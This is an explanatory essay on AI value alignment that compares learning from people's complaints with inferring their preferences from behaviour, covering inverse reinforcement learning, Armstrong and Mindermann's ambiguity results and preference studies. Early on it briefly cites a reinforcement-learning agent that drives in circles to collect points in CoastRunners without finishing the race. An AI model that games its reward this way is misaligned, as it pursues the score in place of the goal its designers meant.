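# Using people's stated dissatisfaction to align AI, compared with inferring preferences from behaviour

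## What a complaint is and how it differs from other evidence of what people want

Value alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence (AI) act according to human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides this task into a technical question of how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question of which values to encode.

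To align an AI system, developers need evidence of what people value, and they can get it in roughly two ways. They can infer what people want from what they do, or they can go by what people say, which is often that something is wrong. A complaint is a person's own report that an outcome is bad. It may come with a reason and a proposed remedy, or with neither. Developers need to know when to trust complaints over inferences from behaviour, and what must be done to a complaint before an AI system can usefully learn from it.

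### Preferences, rewards and welfare

A preference ranks options, so someone who prefers the train to the car ranks the train higher. Economists commonly assume that a person's ranking is complete, meaning that she ranks any two options equally or one above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need a complete ranking. A diner who knows she wants the soup has no reason to work out how she ranks the other nine dishes.

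A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what she chose or did. A stated preference is what she says she wants, whether in a survey answer, an instruction, a rating or a complaint. Revealed preferences have well-documented problems as a guide to what benefits people. But *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) argues that they are hard for other sources of information to displace, because they are simple, robust and finely detailed, and they exist wherever people make choices.

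Engineers represent what an agent wants with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If engineers write the rule by hand, they may get it slightly wrong, and the system will then pursue a slightly wrong goal. In Gabriel's example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a record of what someone did and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. If that function misrepresents what the person wanted, a machine trained on it will have the wrong goal.

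Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes three main theories. Hedonists equate welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists equate it with getting what one wants, though some count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people however they feel about them.

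People can prefer things that reduce their welfare. Suppose a shipyard worker takes a well-paid job installing asbestos insulation without knowing that the dust will damage his lungs. He prefers the job to the alternatives, says so, and turns up every morning, but it is harming him. Gabriel lists ignorance among the causes of people wanting what hurts them, along with addiction and steep discounting of the future, where a small pleasure tonight outweighs a large harm next year.

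According to a research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that a system which follows human preferences will also follow human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that assumption. A ranking leaves out much of what a value means to the person who holds it, and some values may not fit on a common scale at all. The same objection applies to a complaint, which is also only a report about one outcome, but a complaint is made in words and can include the person's reason, which a ranking omits.

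### Four families of methods, and why they usually agree

In December 2018 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong sorted the practical proposals for finding out a person's values into four families.

The largest body of work on inferring what people want relies on their behaviour and assumes that they are roughly rational. For example, when Garry Kasparov played chess against the computer Deep Blue, observers assumed that he was trying to win, rather than trying to lose and playing excellent moves by accident. A second group of methods uses people's explicit statements of their values. A third uses emotions such as regret, surprise and joy as signs that things went worse or better than the person wanted. The fourth constructs a person's values through an idealised procedure, such as working out what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Complaints belong to both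 the second and third groups, because they are statements and regret or annoyance often prompts them.

These are very different things, so it is a little odd that anyone expects measuring them to give the same answer. Armstrong's explanation is that they go together in ordinary life, because people who regret an outcome tend to avoid it the next time and to say that they disliked it. He compares this to a town that has only bright sunshine and snowstorms. A resident who knows the air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover or temperature can guess the other three, and might reasonably think that they all measure the same thing. If it rained or a meteor landed, one measurement would no longer reliably predict the others.

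Armstrong expects a powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations, including some that people would welcome. A world without absolute poverty, for example, would be quite unlike the one in which people formed their habits of choosing, speaking and regretting. In such a world, a person's choices, words and regrets might all suggest different preferences. Asking which to believe would not help much, because they would no longer be connected to each other or to what she values.

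Even in ordinary circumstances, what people say they want agrees only loosely with what they do. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of personalised news had listed in their profiles with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of users, the most-clicked category was among their listed interests, but randomly swapping the lists between users still produced a match for 62%. The overlap between each user's listed interests and the set of categories they read most averaged 0.23, on a scale where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical sets. Random swapping gave 0.16. Listed interests and clicks therefore agreed more than they would by chance, but mainly on each user's top category.

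Armstrong granted that each method fails in familiar settings too. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose at baseball. People don't expect full candour about values in a courtroom or a political debate, and they buy tickets to films that frighten them. Most observers know when to discount such evidence, but nobody has written down a rule for when to do so, and people disagree about it. Armstrong concluded that choosing between the methods requires a theory of what human values are. One reader suggested that combining several methods that fail in different ways might be better. Armstrong agreed, but asked how anyone would recognise a failure without a theory of what the methods were supposed to find.

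### The three levels of a complaint

A complaint contains up to three claims, which require different kinds of knowledge. The person reports that something is wrong. She may also say what she thinks is wrong (a diagnosis) and how she thinks it could be fixed (a remedy).

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes students' messages to ChatGPT under the heading of frustration or dissatisfaction. One student writes only "thats still wrong", which reports that something is wrong without saying what. Another gives a diagnosis by writing "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence". A third proposes a remedy without naming a particular fault, asking the chatbot to "analyze everything more carefully to find the pattern".

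Writers and designers have long treated these levels differently. In a list of writing rules reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), the novelist Neil Gaiman advises that people are "almost always right" when they say a piece of writing doesn't work for them, but "almost always wrong" when they say exactly what is wrong and how to fix it. In Wizards of the Coast's *Twenty Years, Twenty Lessons—Part 3*, a designer of the card game Magic: The Gathering makes the same point about players by comparing them to patients. A doctor first asks how the patient feels, because the patient is the expert on that, but doesn't usually ask the patient to choose the treatment. Both are rules of thumb drawn from long experience with audiences, and neither man counted cases. "Almost always wrong" is probably too strong for a student who can see that the chatbot has the sequence wrong.

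A close precedent in the sociology of law is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), which traces how an injury becomes a legal dispute through naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, a person recognises that an experience has injured her. In blaming, she holds someone at fault for it. In claiming, she asks that party for a remedy. These stages do not exactly match the levels of a complaint. Naming can happen silently, but a complaint has to be expressed. Blaming also identifies who is responsible, while a diagnosis identifies what is wrong. The paper's example of naming is the shipyard, where workers were harmed before they complained. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath.

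People also complain when they are not dissatisfied. The psychology paper *Complaints and complaining* (1996) defines complaints as expressions of dissatisfaction, "whether subjectively experienced or not", which people use to vent emotion or to get something from others. A comfortable hotel guest may complain about the room in the hope of a discount. So even a report that something is wrong is only evidence of dissatisfaction, and people could easily manipulate an AI system that treated it as proof.

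### Ratings, surveys, instructions and inferred complaints

Several other signals resemble complaints closely enough that developers may be tempted to pool them.

A developer can learn from a thumbs-down that something is wrong, but not what. The company also decides in advance which reactions users can register. A button press is a borderline case between a statement and behaviour. *Compass* (2026), a study of social media feeds, lists likes alongside clicks and watch time as behaviour from which platforms infer what users want, although a person who presses "like" usually means to express something.

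The researcher chooses the subject of a survey, while a complainant chooses what to complain about and when. People with no grievance answer a survey as readily as people with one, which helps in comparing the two groups, but someone whose real problem isn't on the questionnaire may have no way to report it.

An instruction concerns what should happen next and need not involve dissatisfaction. Following it to the letter can also go badly, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. In practice, instructions and complaints overlap. One ChatGPT user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, received one, and replied only "SHORTER". That is grammatically an order, but the user had separately marked the chatbot's reply as unsatisfactory, so it was also a complaint that stated only the remedy.

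That exchange comes from *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether software can detect dissatisfaction from what users type. The complaint is inferred, because the user has not reported anything and a program concludes from the conversation that she is unhappy. The simplest programs look for particular words. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, and developers found a routine that flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. An independent developer who analysed the code said the result is a measure of product health and does not change the model's responses.

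Other rules use evidence beyond the user's own words. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' messages to an AI assistant, could label a message "unsatisfied" because the programmer wrote that the answer was useless, because the assistant apologised in its next reply, or because the assistant's last suggestion had caused a new error. The apology is the assistant's behaviour, and the error is a fact about the code. If a programmer pasted in an error message without comment, the label was "cannot judge".

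Saito and colleagues could check such inferences because the users in their data had labelled the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages in 107 English conversations, 17.8% came directly after a reply the user had labelled dissatisfying. The researchers scored each detector by roughly the share of its flags that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings, so flagging at random would score 17.8%. A small language model they trained on the users' messages scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1, given no examples, scored about 26%. Both did better than chance but were far less reliable than being told by the user. The small model scored 32% when it saw only the chatbot's reply, so the user's next message added very little for that model.

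In one error, a user typed a line of code for displaying search results after the chatbot explained how to build a search function. GPT-5.1, when shown both messages, mistook the change of subject for displeasure, although the user had only moved on. This dataset labelled messages as dissatisfied based only on their position in the conversation, so some of the "missed" complaints may have contained no sign of dissatisfaction.

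### A woman and her video feed

A woman watches a video feed on her phone past midnight most nights. She says she wants less of it.

Suppose a woman complains about the videos she watches on her phone every night. Her behaviour suggests that she wants them, because she could put the phone down and sleep but keeps picking another clip. A platform that learns from watch time will treat this as her preference and serve more of the same. Yet she says she wants less, which could mean fewer hours, an earlier finish or a different sort of video.

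Her emotions may depend on when we ask. Perhaps she laughs at half past twelve and by seven regrets staying up, so her feelings alone give conflicting evidence. In an idealised procedure, we would ask what she would want after learning how the late nights affect her and thinking it over calmly. She might decide to stop, or she might decide to keep the hour because it is the only one in the day that belongs to her.

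Theories of welfare also differ on what is good for her. A hedonist would weigh the enjoyment against the tiredness. An objective list theorist would probably count her health, whether or not she minded losing sleep. A desire theorist has to choose between her desire for the next video and her desire for a different kind of evening, and some would favour the second because it concerns her life as a whole.

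Researchers can identify people in a position like hers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts and counted how often they engaged with each kind. It then gave them ten coins to divide among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Participants had a gap between stated and revealed preferences if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content at most one coin. The coins measure a stated preference without requiring a complaint, but they leave out what the woman could add in a sentence, such as that the late nights are making her miserable, that she blames autoplay, and that she would like the app to lock at eleven. She could be right that she is miserable but wrong about the cause, and she might hate the lock even if she is right about both.

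## What behaviour leaves open and what a complaint adds

Even if a platform had a perfect record of every clip the woman watched and every time she put the phone down, its engineers could not tell from it whether she stays up because she values the late hour or because she has trouble stopping. Her complaint might settle the question, but only if the engineers assume something about what complaints mean.

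### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the method. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates its appeal with driving. An engineer who writes the reward function by hand has to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. She can instead record people driving and have a program find weights that score their driving highly.

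In the mathematical version, a person moves between situations, called states, and each action changes the odds of which state comes next. A policy specifies what she does in every state. Suppose she always takes action 1. Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state. P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action 1 and action a. The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is her expected total discounted reward from each state if she carries on as usual. So the condition requires that departing from her habit for one step never leads, on average, to better states.

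Many lists of rewards pass this test. A list of zeros always passes, because it makes every policy equally good, and doubling every number in a passing list gives another passing list. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding rules of thumb, which favour lists that make the observed action better than the next best by a wide margin and lists that are zero in most states. These rules narrow the choice to a single list, but they are not evidence about the person. For the woman with the feed, the wide-margin rule would favour a list in which watching one more clip is far better than going to sleep.

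Behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous even after trivial answers, such as rewards that are zero everywhere, are ruled out. If a sponsor pays a hiker a coin for every metre she climbs and takes one back for every metre she descends, all routes from the hut to the summit earn the same total. The payments give her no reason to change her route, so someone watching her walk could not tell whether the sponsor exists. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem. An observer who sees only expert behaviour can recover the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", which corresponds to the hiker's altitude. This holds even if the observer knows exactly how the world responds to each action and how heavily the expert discounts the future.

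Economists have worked on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two literatures and find that both assume people choose rationally given their beliefs, and that in both, several reward functions can fit the same choices. The methods are still useful. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' preferences, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16–24%. Assuming that drivers choose competently is fairly safe in this case, because most are trying to get somewhere and know roughly how. But if many of them took a bad road out of habit, researchers using this method would infer that they liked it.

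*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a reward function learned from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs can produce good recommendations without measuring how well off anyone is. Such choices reveal only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of output that people compared. The survey concludes that optimising for these choices is not welfare analysis unless there is a further reason to think the learned reward represents what people want.

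### Wants and errors can trade places

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, grant that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which outcomes a person ranks higher. Observers can reduce other ambiguity by watching the person in many different environments. But they show that some ambiguity remains however many environments the observer tries, because it arises from people making mistakes.

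Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases, lapses and blind spots. Applying p to R gives her policy, π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees the policy and has to infer R and p from it. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

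It still can't be done without further assumptions. The woman watches videos past midnight, and here are three people who would behave exactly as she does:

- Someone who values late watching and plans rationally. She watches because it is the best option by her own lights.
- Someone with the opposite reward function, minus R, who is perfectly anti-rational. She hates late watching and reliably picks whatever she likes least.
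- Someone whose planner ignores her reward function altogether. She watches whatever she wants, and she could want anything, or nothing.

An observer who rejects the anti-rational woman, as everyone does, is relying on something other than the record of behaviour, since all three women would have behaved the same way. For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a procedure that turns reward functions into policies) connects the two, because a planner can turn every reward function into that same policy.

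A machine that guesses the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from research on corrupted reward signals to show that if the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

The same ambiguity shows up in simple machines. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch may override the agent's preference for the first button, let it press the second button it preferred all along, or change what it likes. Knowing the agent's complete program doesn't settle which explanation is right. Similarly, suppose the woman used to read novels before bed and then installed the video app. The app may have overridden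 her preference for novels, freed her from novels she was reading out of duty, or changed her taste.

A reader of that post objected that the agent, like a retractable pen, has no values. Armstrong replied that many human values, particularly unexamined ones, behave like the agent and its buttons, because considerations that may or may not be relevant change them. The objection is fair for the agent, but it is less help to an engineer building a feed for someone who clearly wants things.

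### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

The natural way to choose between explanations of someone's behaviour is Occam's razor. Of the many theories that fit their data, scientists usually prefer simple ones, and the theory that a woman always does the opposite of what she wants seems needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the explanation that the woman is anti-rational is barely more complex than the explanation that she is sensible, because a programmer who has code for a sensible planner and reward function can get the reversed pair by adding a minus sign to each. A preference for short programs therefore can't separate what a person wants from its exact opposite.

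Other absurd explanations are short as well. One has a planner that outputs the observed policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Anyone who has the policy can build these with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be. (Someone could rig a programming language so that the sensible explanation came out shortest, and the proof therefore assumes a language in which simple operations have short programs.)

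Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, so Occam's razor would favour the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A full explanation would have to cover why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

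Armstrong and Mindermann present this part only as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person and an account of everything she would do are both surely long, and it isn't clear which is longer. If people work by wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple recipe for getting from behaviour to wants, which they call indicative rather than a proof. The argument from the minus signs doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that Occam's razor is not a complete solution.

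### How people read each other anyway

People work out what others want all the time. A man who sees his wife staring at the last slice of cake can reasonably guess that she wants it, and she will often confirm it. Many readers conclude from this that the theorem must contain a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too. If people agree about each other's wants, they must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and they can't have learned these assumptions from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. The husband, for example, doesn't consider that his wife might hate cake and keep failing to avoid it.

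In the second of two posts called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tries to make some of these assumptions visible by varying the anchoring experiment. In the ordinary version, people offer less for a product after hearing an unrelated low number. Almost everyone calls this a bias rather than a genuine desire to pay prices close to random numbers. In another version, the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, and the insulted ones offer less. That looks more reasonable. If the exchange will also be broadcast to the world, Armstrong would call offering less perfectly rational. In each case something changes the price a buyer will offer, and we judge whether the change is a bias by whether people care about what caused it. The record of prices offered could not have shown us that people care about pride but not about random numbers.

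The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite 1974 work on a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions are probably good enough for the cake example, but they are less reliable for interpreting the behaviour of a stranger from another culture, or how people use a kind of app that has existed for only a few years.

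A machine doesn't come with these assumptions, so someone has to put them in, and often does so without noticing. An engineer who trains a program to spot videos that people "don't really want" has to pick examples using her own sense of what people really want. That may be fine if she realises she is doing it and checks whether other people would pick the same ones.

It may be possible to learn more about what a person wants by looking at how she thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice, who has a full house, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call is rational under either reward function, though the two are exact opposites. Someone who could read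 her thoughts as a computer program might see whether she was estimating odds or studying Bob's face, provided the program's labels meant what they seemed to mean. Nobody can yet read a person that way, but they can ask her and then decide whether to believe her answer.

### What it takes to believe a complaint

A complaint comes directly from the person, but it is still behaviour and doesn't by itself show what they want. An observer could explain the woman's complaint about her feed by supposing that she likes complaining, or that she loves the feed and is anti-rational about describing it. Complaints help only if the observer adds an assumption that connects them to what people want.

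In the first *Normative assumptions* post, Armstrong works through a small example. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal chances, and then says that she is happy or unhappy with the gift. Her reward function has four weights, any of which can be negative:

- a is how much more she values getting the sword than the iPhone.
- b is how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever she got.
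- c is how much more she likes saying "happy" if she got the sword.
- d is how much more she likes saying "happy" if she got the iPhone.

She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the iPhone. If she is fully rational, saying "happy" after the sword must be at least as good for her as saying "unhappy", so b + c ≥ 0. After the iPhone, saying "happy" must be no better for her than saying "unhappy", so b + d ≤ 0. If she is fully anti-rational, both inequalities reverse.

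The weight *a* doesn't appear in either condition, because chance picked the gift. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with a strong preference for the iPhone; she might just enjoy announcing that she is happy whenever she is holding a sword. Armstrong adds the normative assumption that expressed regret is accurate, so her words count as evidence about which gift she prefers. The weight *a* must then be at least zero, which rules out a secret preference for the iPhone.

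One odd case is still consistent with the assumption. An anti-rational person could want the sword and want to lie by saying she is unhappy, but fail at the lie and tell the truth because she is anti-rational. The assumption settles which gift she wants, but not whether she is any good at getting what she wants. This matters in practice because a machine that helps her has to distinguish the choices it should follow from those it should expect to go wrong.

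Her later choices can help narrow down the explanations. Suppose she can affect her chance of getting the sword. The observer can rule out a fully anti-rational planner if she tries to get it and then says she is glad to have it, and a fully rational one if she avoids it and then says she wanted it. Mixed cases remain, such as someone who is rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them. But these need a separate rule for each kind of decision, which makes them more complex, and they need more rules as the experiment is varied. So once the observer assumes that her words are accurate, simplicity becomes a useful way to choose between explanations.

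What people say about their preferences and regrets can't always be taken at face value. Someone who says she loves a present may be being polite to the relative who just gave it to her, or she may be talking about a different present. Armstrong concludes that whether expressed regret is genuine depends on context "in a complicated way", which undoes much of the progress made by assuming that stated regret is often correct. If the rule for when to believe people has a long list of exceptions, an observer can no longer use simplicity to tell it apart from a long list of biases. The assumption still helps somewhat, but Armstrong also warns that a machine built on it alone might just minimise regret.

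Armstrong treats a normative assumption as part of the definition of what a person wants, because no observation could show that it is correct. One reader objected that this presupposes there is no fact of the matter about values. Whoever is right, engineers have to choose an assumption because they can't infer it from the data.

They could ask people when to believe them. An observer might ask the woman whether her regret at seven in the morning is usually sincere, or have other people label which statements are lies. In the second *Normative assumptions* post, Armstrong points out that this still relies on human answers. Someone who misleads others about her views can also mislead them about her honesty, and other people's labels would reflect their own biases. He still thinks this is better than nothing, and suggests that developers first train a system to recognise the main emotions and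 the stories people tell about themselves, then let it use these to interpret people's answers. He admits that the training labels would be human answers too.

### Treating words and actions as evidence

The sword example treats regret as either accurate or not, but engineers need a complaint to be able to shift their view of what someone wants without settling it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a way to do this for both words and actions. It treats everything a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody offered her a choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. A robot that finds shoes lined up neatly by the door can infer that somebody took the trouble to arrange them.

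If each option leads to a definite outcome, the probability that she picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that she had. The function ψ, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, turns an option into an outcome that the reward function r can score. It is needed because a sentence such as "less of this, please" has no reward of its own, while an evening with fewer videos does. The number β describes how reliably she chooses what is better for her. At zero she picks at random. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3.

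Economists use the same formula but often explain the randomness differently. In their explanation, the person may be making no mistake and choosing for reasons the observer can't see. The woman may watch on some nights and not others because of what happened at work.

The formula still has Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Multiplying β and every reward by −1 doesn't change the probabilities, because the two minus signs cancel. Researchers rule out the anti-rational woman by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption, though hardly anyone would argue with it.

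More questionably, the formula assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This lets an observer infer how much someone cares from how often she makes mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what happens without this assumption. If the observer assumes only that a person is learning from experience and will eventually do about as well as she could have, then in general he can work out only her favourite action in each situation. With the formula, he can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visits each situation. But the paper notes that the formula is a poor model of human limitations, since a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly to make mistakes in exactly these proportions.

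To apply the method to a complaint, an engineer has to decide what else the person might have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing at options nobody listed is risky, because a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey literally by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a platform could satisfy the woman's request for less video by showing her none. But she could have deleted the app herself and didn't, which is some evidence that she wants to keep part of it.

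The engineer also needs to know what the woman is comparing her evenings with. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. They therefore read a punishment as a sign that the person prefers the expected behaviour to what the robot did. A complaint probably works similarly. It is evidence that the woman had a better evening in mind, but it doesn't establish how bad this one was.

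### The video feed in numbers

The arithmetic is simpler with only two possibilities, that she values the late watching or that she doesn't. The probability that she doesn't starts at 50%. The probabilities that follow are invented to show the method.

First, she watches late. Suppose the chance of this is 0.9 if she values it and 0.7 if she doesn't, because people often do things at midnight that they don't value. Multiply each starting probability by the matching chance, and then divide by the total:

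(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

So the watching has moved the estimate by only six points. It is weak evidence, since she would probably have watched either way.

Then she complains. Suppose the chance of a complaint is 0.4 if she doesn't value the late watching, and 0.1 if she does:

(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 76%

Her complaint changes the estimate much more than her watching does, because she is four times as likely to complain if she doesn't value the videos. Only this ratio affects the estimate, so complaints can be rare and still informative. Chances of 0.04 and 0.01 would also give 76%. If she were equally likely to complain either way, the ratio would be one and the estimate would stay at 44%. A reader of Armstrong's post on regret imagined such a person, with a "hyperregret disorder" that made her regret every choice. Her regrets would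 be sincere, but they wouldn't help an engineer infer her preferences.

The normative assumption is now in the gap between 0.4 and 0.1. An engineer who uses those numbers has assumed that people are more likely to complain about something they don't value, which she could not have learned from any amount of watch time. The numbers for watching also contain an assumption, about self-control. Suppose she believed that people hardly ever watch what they don't value, and set that chance at 0.05 instead of 0.7. Watching would then lower the estimate from 50% to 5%, and the same complaint would raise it only to 18%. The platform would keep serving videos to a woman who had asked it to stop, and its calculations would be correct given the engineer's assumptions.

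Multiplying the chances together also assumes that, once we know whether she values the late watching, learning that she watched would not change how likely we think she is to complain. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine several kinds of signal. It could easily be false, because a bad day at work might make her both watch more and complain more about everything. Suppose that among people who value late watching, those who have just done it complain with probability 0.2 rather than 0.1. The estimate would then be 61% instead of 76%. Using the chance of a complaint among people who have already watched late would fix this, if anyone can measure it.

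A second complaint would raise the estimate from 76% to 93% if it were independent of the first. But if she is only resending the same message because nobody answered, it adds little or nothing, and a system that counted it as new evidence would become very confident based on one bad night.

A real system needs a source for these probabilities. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes learning how people act from cases in which their reward function is already known, instead of assuming a formula. For the feed, this would mean finding out what some people really think of their late watching, most likely by asking them, and then counting how many of them watch and how many complain.

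## Deciding whether to ask people or observe them

An engineer who wants to know whether the woman values her late-night videos can spend the budget on recording more of her behaviour or on asking her. Several studies have compared the two methods, and their results differ, partly because they define success differently. Some check whether a method predicts what people do next, and others check whether it matches what people say they want.

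### Predicting choices between lotteries

A traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and it books one with an extremely long layover. She would never have picked that flight, but she didn't think to rule it out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses a case like this to explain why an agent might learn more from people's past choices than from their instructions.

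Ellis and Huang tested the idea with lotteries. Each of the 267 American adults in their analysis chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute writing. They then chose between 13 new pairs of similar lotteries. The researchers gave one agent a person's first 13 choices and another the person's instruction, and had each predict the new choices. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A lottery that one of the agents picked could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

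The agent that saw the person's choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent that saw the instruction was right 71% of the time. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so seeing the choices added nine points and seeing the instruction added six.

Some choices were much more informative than others. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, raised the score only to 68%, but two from hard pairs, where the average payouts were closer, raised it enough to match the written instruction. This may be the experiment's most useful result for system designers, because answering two well-chosen questions is less work for users than writing a paragraph about their attitude to risk.

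Ellis and Huang then had Claude write an instruction from each person's 13 choices. An agent using these instructions scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the score with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the human ones, and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. So these preferences can be put into words, but most people didn't manage it. Claude needed to see the choices first, so its instructions are no substitute for observing people. The result also depended on the model. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it scored 71%, no better than with the human instructions.

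Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Instructions did worst for people whose choices departed from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair only divides both chances in the first by four, so under the standard theory the preference shouldn't change. The experiment could detect up to four such reversals per person. Among people with none, the two sources did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the instruction's score by 4.1 points and the choices' score by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that instructions suffer more because people with more complicated tastes have more to explain.

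Participants also chose which source to give an agent. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is not significantly better than chance. A settings page that let users choose between "learn from what I do" and "follow what I tell you" would therefore probably not match them reliably with the source that works better for them. Developers can't avoid the question by supplying both sources, because the choice of model partly determines which one the agent follows. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49% of the time.

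Agents in this experiment were scored on whether they matched what the same person chose next, which gives past choices an advantage. Suppose a woman keeps taking long shots and regretting it. An agent that learns from her choices scores well by repeating her mistake, while one that obeys her written request, "don't let me take long shots", loses points. Neither score shows which lottery was better for her, so the experiment can't show whether people's words or their choices are a better guide to their welfare. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that agents are harder to evaluate when people's words and choices differ, for instance because people give too much weight to the present.

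Instructions also differ from complaints. Participants had to describe in advance how to decide between gambles they hadn't seen. Someone who complains is reacting to a particular outcome and may only need to say that it is bad, which is probably easier. To compare complaints with choices, the researchers would have had to show people the agent's picks and let them object.

### What people say they want from a feed

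Researchers who study social media often use the opposite standard and judge a feed by what its users say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the study with the mock feed and the ten coins, young adults gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they didn't engage with the high-quality ones more often. The sample was only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded four others for showing no gap, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are.

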